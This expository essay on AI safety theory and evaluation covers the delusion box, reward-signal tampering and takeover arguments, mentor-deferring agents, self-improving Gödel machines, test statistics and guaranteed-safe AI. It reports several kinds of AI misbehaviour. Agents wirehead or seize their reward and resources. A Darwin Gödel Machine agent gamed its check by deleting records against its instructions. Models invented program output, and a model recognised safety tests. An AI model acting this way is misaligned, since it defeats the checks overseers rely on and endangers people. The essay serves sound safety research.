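*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this problem as a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world returns, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

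The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and, if the box does exist, expects an average reward of r per cycle without using it. Using the box is then worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since no reward can exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r is 0.5.

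Ring and Orseau argue that two other designs fail in the same way. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations has the box produce them, and an agent that tries to predict its percepts has the box make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from fake percepts. But its designers can't use rewards to direct it to a task. They present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

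"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" also considers an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent already gets the maximum reward by using the delusion box to alter its own inputs, so it can lose reward only if its code is changed. The paper argues that, in a simplified case, this agent behaves exactly like one whose sole aim is to survive, meaning to keep its code intact.

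Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its percepts. The agent would then gain nothing from percepts it knew were fake. This requires an accurate model, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. If the agent learns its values from people, it might also change the people so that they are easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another.

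### Interfering with the reward

The delusion box is hypothetical, but in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that any sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from a signal has a similar incentive. In the chess example, one hypothesis is that winning produces reward, and another is that the signal does. Both fit every game in which the operators send the signal correctly. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the signal.

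The agent can test which hypothesis is right by sending the signal itself. Suppose it wins half its games and must give up one game to run the test. If the signal hypothesis is right, it can then earn 1 in every remaining cycle. These are the same rewards as in the earlier example of AIXI's exploration, so with 99 games left the agent runs the test if it gives the signal hypothesis a probability above 1 per cent.

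The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers intended.
4. The test that separates the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. An agent with enough different actions available can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
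6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions imply that people would probably fail to stop the agent. Even after securing its reward, it would benefit from using more energy and equipment to make interruptions less likely. According to the University of Oxford's account of the paper, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns probabilities to the assumptions and argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 35 per cent.

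Each assumption can fail. A chess program that can only output legal moves has no way to send the signal. An agent that plans for a single game gains too little from the test unless it assigns the signal hypothesis a probability above one half. An agent that imitates people has no reason to maximise the signal. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons and imitation among the possible remedies, and describe their concerns about them.

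A more basic objection is that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. AIXI calculates expected reward whenever it acts. A reinforcement-learning program uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the resulting network may never represent reward. If the network never interfered with its reward signal during training, training never strengthened that behaviour. Even a network that could predict the result of interfering might not do it, just as a monk might refuse a drug he knows would feel better than meditation. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this objection among its topics.

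The objection is a good reason not to apply the conclusion automatically to every model trained with rewards. It amounts to denying the third assumption, or denying that the system plans towards reward. But a network that doesn't pursue reward may still pursue something its designers didn't intend, and one that interferes during training will learn to do it more often.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

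Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids unprecedented events, even without being told which events are bad. It keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

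Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns 94 per cent probability to a world where the right button always gives a reward of 1, and 6 per cent to one where pressing it ends all reward. AIXI would press right. With β at 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first world and also presses right. With β at 0.95, it has to keep both worlds, so pressing right is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent presses left.

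Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it has a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. In each cycle, the agent randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the mentor's expected reward in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

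Their safety theorem relies on the same device as the dogmatic prior, which kept AIXI obedient with a threat it could never test. For an event E, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, the agent's class of possible worlds includes one that copies the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Because the two worlds are identical until then, no evidence before E can favour one over the other. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

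The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the weight of the copy relative to it. If c is 1/1024 and w is a half, keeping this risk below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be at most about 0.000005. If w is 2^(−100), it requires about 10^(−35). Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, since that experience could raise the weight of the true world considerably.

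The theorem concerns who causes the event, and the event may still happen. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and one that pays ½. The agent learns to prefer the first, so an initially unsure observer will eventually be 99 per cent certain that the choices aren't fair tosses. If E is the event that the observer reaches this certainty, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the final choice that triggers E to the mentor. Likewise, the agent might take all but the last step towards a dangerous situation that the mentor would never have reached alone, and the mentor might then take the last step.

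### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) obtain a similar result from a simpler design. Their agent maximises expected reward under a universal mixture, as AIXI does. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent sees little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose.

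A mentor takes over for one cycle whenever the agent's expected value is −1 or less, on a scale where a constant reward of r has value r. If L is 1,024, a 0.2 per cent chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger a takeover. Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) in cycle t, so that the agent can learn from them. These random takeovers last for a period that grows slowly with t.

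The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never consults. Over the first T cycles, the number in which the agent does noticeably worse than this mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the fraction of such cycles shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that the prior includes the true environment and that real rewards are never negative.

These guarantees take a very long time to become useful. Suppose each cycle counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Under the theorem's schedule, mentors take over at random and would be in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million cycles, 26 per cent after a billion and 4 per cent after a trillion. With L at 1,024, a single mentor and an environment with a weight of 2^(−100), the explicit limit on the agent's shortfall is uninformative until about 10²⁵ cycles. Real performance could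 be much better than the limit, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

The safety theorem measures how easily a program could pick out the present moment. "Stop the first time the laboratory loses power" might be a short program that reads the history and halts at exactly that moment. The prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the program halts and pays −L from then on. The shorter the program, the more weight this environment has. If K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises an event E, the agent's own planner never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

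L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that depends on the reference machine. Unlike the 2020 result, this one has no failure probability and doesn't depend on the complexity of the true environment.

The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it. This could stop the agent from using a delusion box, if a short enough program can recognise the first use of one. But setting L to 1,024 covers only events for which K(E) and C add up to 10 bits or less. Covering a total of 100 bits requires L to be about 10³⁰. The main term in the limit on the agent's shortfall grows with the square of L, so more protection weakens the guarantee of performance.

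The protection also weakens as E recurs. If L is 1,024 times the required minimum, mentors must cause E at least 37 times before the agent can cause it.

All the mentors must be safe, because any of them may take over. They must never cause a catastrophe, even in situations that the agent or another mentor has created, but they don't have to recognise every catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen say the feasibility of this requirement needs study. If the mentors are short programs and L is large enough, the agent never takes an action that all of them would rule out.

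Because the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, it may avoid a harmless achievement that no mentor can reach. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Like AIXI, the agent is uncomputable.

### Deferring with an imperfect predictor

Any working version would have to estimate its expected value with an approximate model. Suppose the model's probability for any set of outcomes is wrong by at most b, whichever policy the agent considers, and that imperfect planning lowers the estimate by at most ζ. Suwandi proves, for finite lifetimes, that the approximate agent makes the same decision about deferring as the ideal one if the ideal value is further from the threshold than

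(L + 1) × b + ζ

In Golden Handcuffs the threshold is −1 and no value can exceed 1, so a decision not to defer has a margin of at most 2. With L at 1,024, the formula can guarantee such a decision only if b is below about 0.002. Even if no policy the agent considers makes any situation more than four times as likely as in training, Suwandi's bound ensures that b is this small only when the model's KL divergence from the ideal mixture is below about 0.000003 bits per episode. In the harder of the coin-and-symbol experiments described earlier, the best transformer had a gap of roughly 2 bits over 1,024 symbols.

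A builder could instead raise the threshold by (L + 1) × b, which ensures that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. But if b is 0.01, the new threshold is 9.25. No estimate can exceed 1, so the mentor would make every decision.

The requirement is hardest to meet in unusual situations, where deferring may matter most. If a situation arises in only one training episode in 10,000, the gap after it may be 10,000 times the average over whole episodes.

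The approximate agent can be less safe than the ideal one even if both defer in the same situations. Suwandi returns to the two equally likely tasks with opposite rewards for the left and right buttons, where a tiny error in the model can decide which button the agent presses. If the rule is to defer only when the best option has a value of 0 or less, neither agent defers. Suppose the bad event is getting no reward. If the ideal agent presses left and the approximate one presses right, the bad event happens to the approximate agent in the task where only the left button gives a reward.

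This doesn't contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which also restricts the actions their ideal agent takes when it doesn't defer. An approximate version would need its own guarantee for those actions, and Suwandi leaves this as an open problem.

### What a builder can take from the theorems

The theorems give exact conditions for safety, but no evidence that an existing model meets them. Telling a language model to ask a person whenever it is unsure copies the deference in Golden Handcuffs, but the proof depends on the prior, which must keep some weight on the possibility that any simple, unprecedented event leads to disaster. The transformers that matched exact Bayesian mixtures did so over narrow classes of sources. A model could match a narrow mixture perfectly and still have no hypothesis in which a new action is dangerous, so it would have no basis for deferring.

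Ebtekar and Cohen hope builders can adapt existing training methods, if deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They also call for experiments on whether any setting of L makes an agent both cautious enough and useful enough for real tasks.

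## What can proof and what can testing show about a capable system?

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a theorem about how an ideal agent must behave, and they call for experiments that would measure how an agent does behave. Two self-improving programs show the value of each kind of evidence. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving the change worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers built in 2025, changes its code first and then tests the result.

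### Proof before change

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary program for earning reward and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher can read and replace the machine's software, including its own code. Its proofs start from axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. These describe the hardware, the starting code, the resources each step uses, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment. That knowledge may be as vague as "the environment is computable".

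The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. Suppose it has 1,000 cycles left and earns 0.5 per cycle. A rewrite would take 10 cycles to install, earn 0.6 per cycle after that, and end the search. Its total is 990 × 0.6 = 594, more than the 500 the machine would earn by never changing. But if another 20 cycles of searching would turn up a rewrite that also takes 10 cycles to install and earns 0.9 per cycle, continuing is worth 20 × 0.5 + 970 × 0.9 = 883. Switching now is then the worse choice, so if the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that it should switch now.

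Schmidhuber calls any change that passes this test globally optimal, because "continuing to search" includes every rewrite the machine might find later. The guarantee is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher. It also requires consistent axioms, because any statement follows from inconsistent ones.

Some proofs might be short. Schmidhuber suggests starting the machine with AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, which spends a very long time checking proofs before its first action. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever always brings the highest reward, a proof of a few lines could show that the machine should stop checking proofs and press the lever.

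In other cases no proof exists. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine must ignore some real improvements, as well as any it cannot prove with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry anyone, because people can't do much without a proof either, but engineers adopt unproved improvements all the time. For example, a new search tool may help a coding program or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

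### Change before measurement

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the proof requirement for this reason. They started with one coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and some software that let it run commands and view or overwrite files. Their system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be picked and having many offspring makes it less likely, but every agent keeps some chance.
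2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent can be kept even if it doesn't beat its parent. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent, and promising agents undergo more tests. The best agent's lineage included two drops in score. Keeping these lower-scoring agents is an advantage over simple trial and error, which would have discarded them and their descendants.

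The agents went through 80 rounds of changes, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects. The best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on that benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One useful change let the agent replace a short piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. Another made the agent attempt a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt.

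Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find what produced the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so earlier improvements could not help it make later ones. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent. Both versions did worse than the full system. The evolved software also helped when they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model used during the search, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5 per cent with the evolved software and 19 per cent with the original. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, but the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. The system had therefore found some software improvements that were useful beyond the benchmark used to find them.

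The language model sometimes claimed to have run a program and invented the output. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same evolutionary procedure to reduce this, scoring each new agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks. One agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2 after two rounds of changes, but it had removed part of the record that the automatic check relied on, against its instructions, and had not fixed the underlying problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

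Later systems have extended the empirical approach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. This brings the machine closer to Schmidhuber's rule, which also counts a change's later consequences. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the method for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a successor to their system, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. Schmidhuber's earlier work had used measured rewards too. His *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) describes programs from the 1990s that had to keep increasing their reward per unit of time.

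A Gödel machine's proof would justify believing that a change raises expected utility in every situation the axioms allow. A test score of 50 per cent justifies believing that one agent solves about half of one kind of programming problem under the test's conditions. Neither shows that the system is doing what people want. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two bits of input are both 1. A machine that proved it could set those bits itself would satisfy his rule by setting them, just as AIXI would satisfy its own reward rule by using a delusion box.

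### What a clean record shows

Testers often want to show that something almost never happens. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is

(1 − p)^1000

which is 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. A clean record of 1,000 trials therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A system that failed at that rate would still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

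If a system completes n trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without an intervention. To rule the rate out with 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to drive three million miles without one.

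The trials must also be independent. A thousand prompts may consist of 20 ideas with 50 wordings each. If the system handles all wordings of an idea in the same way, the tester has only 20 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 14 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used just three tasks to check for invented output, because an agent that invents output on one task is likely to do it on others. That was reasonable for guiding a search, but in a safety test, three independent trials without a failure would leave failure rates of up to 63 per cent possible.

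Choosing the best performer weakens the evidence further. Suppose 80 agents each fail 5 per cent of the time, and each faces 50 trials. About six will have a clean record by luck, and a developer who picks one of those six has not found a safer agent. Something similar may have happened on the Polyglot benchmark. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7 per cent when Zhang and colleagues rightly retested it on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the smaller set wasn't simply easier.

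A limit on the failure rate applies only to use that resembles the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. The cars' record from calmer traffic would then understate how often they fail. Changing tasks weaken the guarantees for approximate predictors in the same way.

The problem is harder when people want a system to fail. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for several months before its release, and users still got around its safety precautions within a day. In the worst case, somebody has trained a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret signal. If the signal is a random string of 40 bits, a million random tests have about a one in a million chance of including it.

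### When the score is wrong

All these calculations assume that the tester can recognise a failure. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if every unaudited problem is sound.

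The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests make scores too low and prior exposure can make them too high, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. The errors matter less when comparing the original and evolved agents, because both used the same language model and faced the same tests. Even so, better software might help a model use solutions it had memorised.

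Cheating causes a different problem, because testers have to decide how to count it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its June 2026 estimates varied widely depending on how it counted cheating, and it did not consider them robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, completing 40 honestly, failing 40 and cheating on 20. Counting the cheating as success gives a success rate of 60 per cent, so the time horizon is longer than eight hours. Counting it as failure gives 40 per cent, so the horizon is shorter. Leaving those attempts out gives 50 per cent, so the horizon is eight hours.

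The right choice depends on what the test is for. Someone estimating the harm a model could do might count a cheating attempt as a sign of ability, while someone deciding whether to give it a job would count it as a failure.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. Such a remark does not prove that the model would otherwise have behaved worse, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves 2 per cent of the time in real use, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.2 per cent of all tests, and has a 14 per cent chance of passing 1,000 of them without misbehaving once. If it recognised every test, it would pass them all, and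 more tests of the same kind would not help.

### Proof about an AI system

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in very capable AI. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the system's actions would do. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

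The system can be a neural network nobody understands, as long as the verifier can check the network or each of its outputs. For example, a network might steer a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must never hit anyone while moving. In the world model, the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second, and people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. A simple safety program stops the robot whenever a person comes within 3 metres.

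The robot needs 1.2 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop, and in that time a person can walk 1.65 metres towards it. The total is 2.85 metres, so the robot always stops in time. This argument covers every route the robot or the person might take, including routes that no tester would think of. It requires only a limit on how fast people can move, not a prediction of what they will do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because an accurate and understandable model of a person may be unattainable.

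On a wet floor the robot might slow only half as quickly. It would then need 2.2 metres and 2.1 seconds to stop, during which a person could walk another 3.15 metres. A safety distance of 3 metres would be too short. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about braking would no longer hold in the warehouse.

Critics think this problem rules out more ambitious guarantees. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving a new molecule won't harm people would require quantum chemistry and an understanding of the human body that science doesn't have. It says the proposals need, among other things, a thousand years of progress in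 microbiology.

The specification may be just as hard to write. A rule about distance is easy to formalise, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harmful advice" is not, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A specification could instead forbid advice the system believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

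Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing, since they also assume that future conditions will resemble the test. But it doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model. They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because a plan requires accurate predictions only about what happens as it is carried out, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to read or check the AI's picture of the world.

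Their other reply is to include the model's errors in the calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.0001, this is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. Because ε measures how well the model matches the world, it has to be estimated from observations and cannot come from the proof. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent checks with no failures, under conditions like those in which the system will work. The guarantee for the complete system is therefore subject to the limits of testing.

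### From proving AI safe to proving software correct

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the programme's budget as £59 million and describes nine teams working on applications. One team wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Learning programs might do this well, but grid operators had not adopted them because the programs lacked safety guarantees.

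The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, according to METR's measurements among others. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, but now expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

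His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. The original plan was partly meant to build support for an international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann reports that a timely agreement has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient by using AI to produce software and other designs that come with proofs.

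There is good evidence that this narrower goal is achievable. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the protocol behind the Signal messaging service in four weeks and found no new weaknesses. When DeepMind tested the method on older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed and the method identified the flaws. People still had to guide and review the work at key stages.

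These proofs concern ordinary software, whose rules people wrote down completely. They do not show that any AI system is safe, including the one that wrote the proof. But nobody has to trust that AI, because a small separate program can check every step of its proof. Dalrymple expects such a checker to be harder to game than a set of tests, since a proof must cover all cases.

The specification can still be incomplete. Suppose an AI has to write a sorting program and prove that the output is always in order. A program that always outputs an empty list meets this requirement, because the specification doesn't also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Ammann accepts that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools that help people find such gaps. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also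 supports using AI to write verified software, but argues, correctly on the evidence so far, that this cannot replace work on making AI itself safe.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to have to provide one, as makers of other dangerous technology do. They compare this change to the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later helped reduce the rate to under 0.4 per cent a decade. Engineers still had to test their steel, but they could use theory to work out what the results implied for a bridge before it was built.

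A limited number of tests can establish much more when combined with an argument. Suppose two monitors watch an AI system for dangerous requests, and each misses one in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one dangerous request in a million. Testing the pair directly would take about three million trials without a miss to establish a rate that low, while testing each monitor separately would take only about 3,000 per monitor.

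This calculation holds only if the monitors fail independently. If they learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot. A shared blind spot affecting only one request in 10,000 would make the combined failure rate about a hundred times higher than calculated. If researchers could identify the internal features each monitor relies on, they might find that both look for the same words. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to apply the same reasoning to the parts of a single network, but that requires dividing the network into parts whose failures people can understand, which interpretability researchers are still working on.

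Zhang and colleagues' safety precautions amount to a small, informal safety case. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, restricted it to editing its own code, and kept a record of all changes. Their report of finding no harmful behaviour would be weak evidence alone, but it is more convincing alongside the isolation, which would have limited the damage from anything they missed. The agent that tampered with its own record shows that a check an agent can edit is much less reliable than one outside its reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping a part of the system that agents cannot modify and that can stop the rest.

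A safety case also needs someone who can reject it. Ammann notes that a regulator must have good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use. For the most powerful models, the developer still largely decides whether to accept the safety case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies on Risk Reports that the company prepares about its own models. Semafor reported that the new version dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

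For narrower systems, Ammann describes a design that keeps testing a proof's assumptions during use. A main controller does the work, a monitor compares events with the world model, and a simpler backup takes over if they disagree. In the warehouse, the monitor could measure how quickly the robot slows down each time it brakes. If the measurements showed that the floor had halved the robot's braking power, the monitor could limit the robot to 1 metre per second. The robot would then take 1.1 seconds and 0.6 metres to stop, while a person could walk 1.65 metres. Together they would cover 2.25 metres, so the 3-metre rule would be safe again. The monitor could still be too late if the robot first reached the wet floor at full speed with someone in its path.
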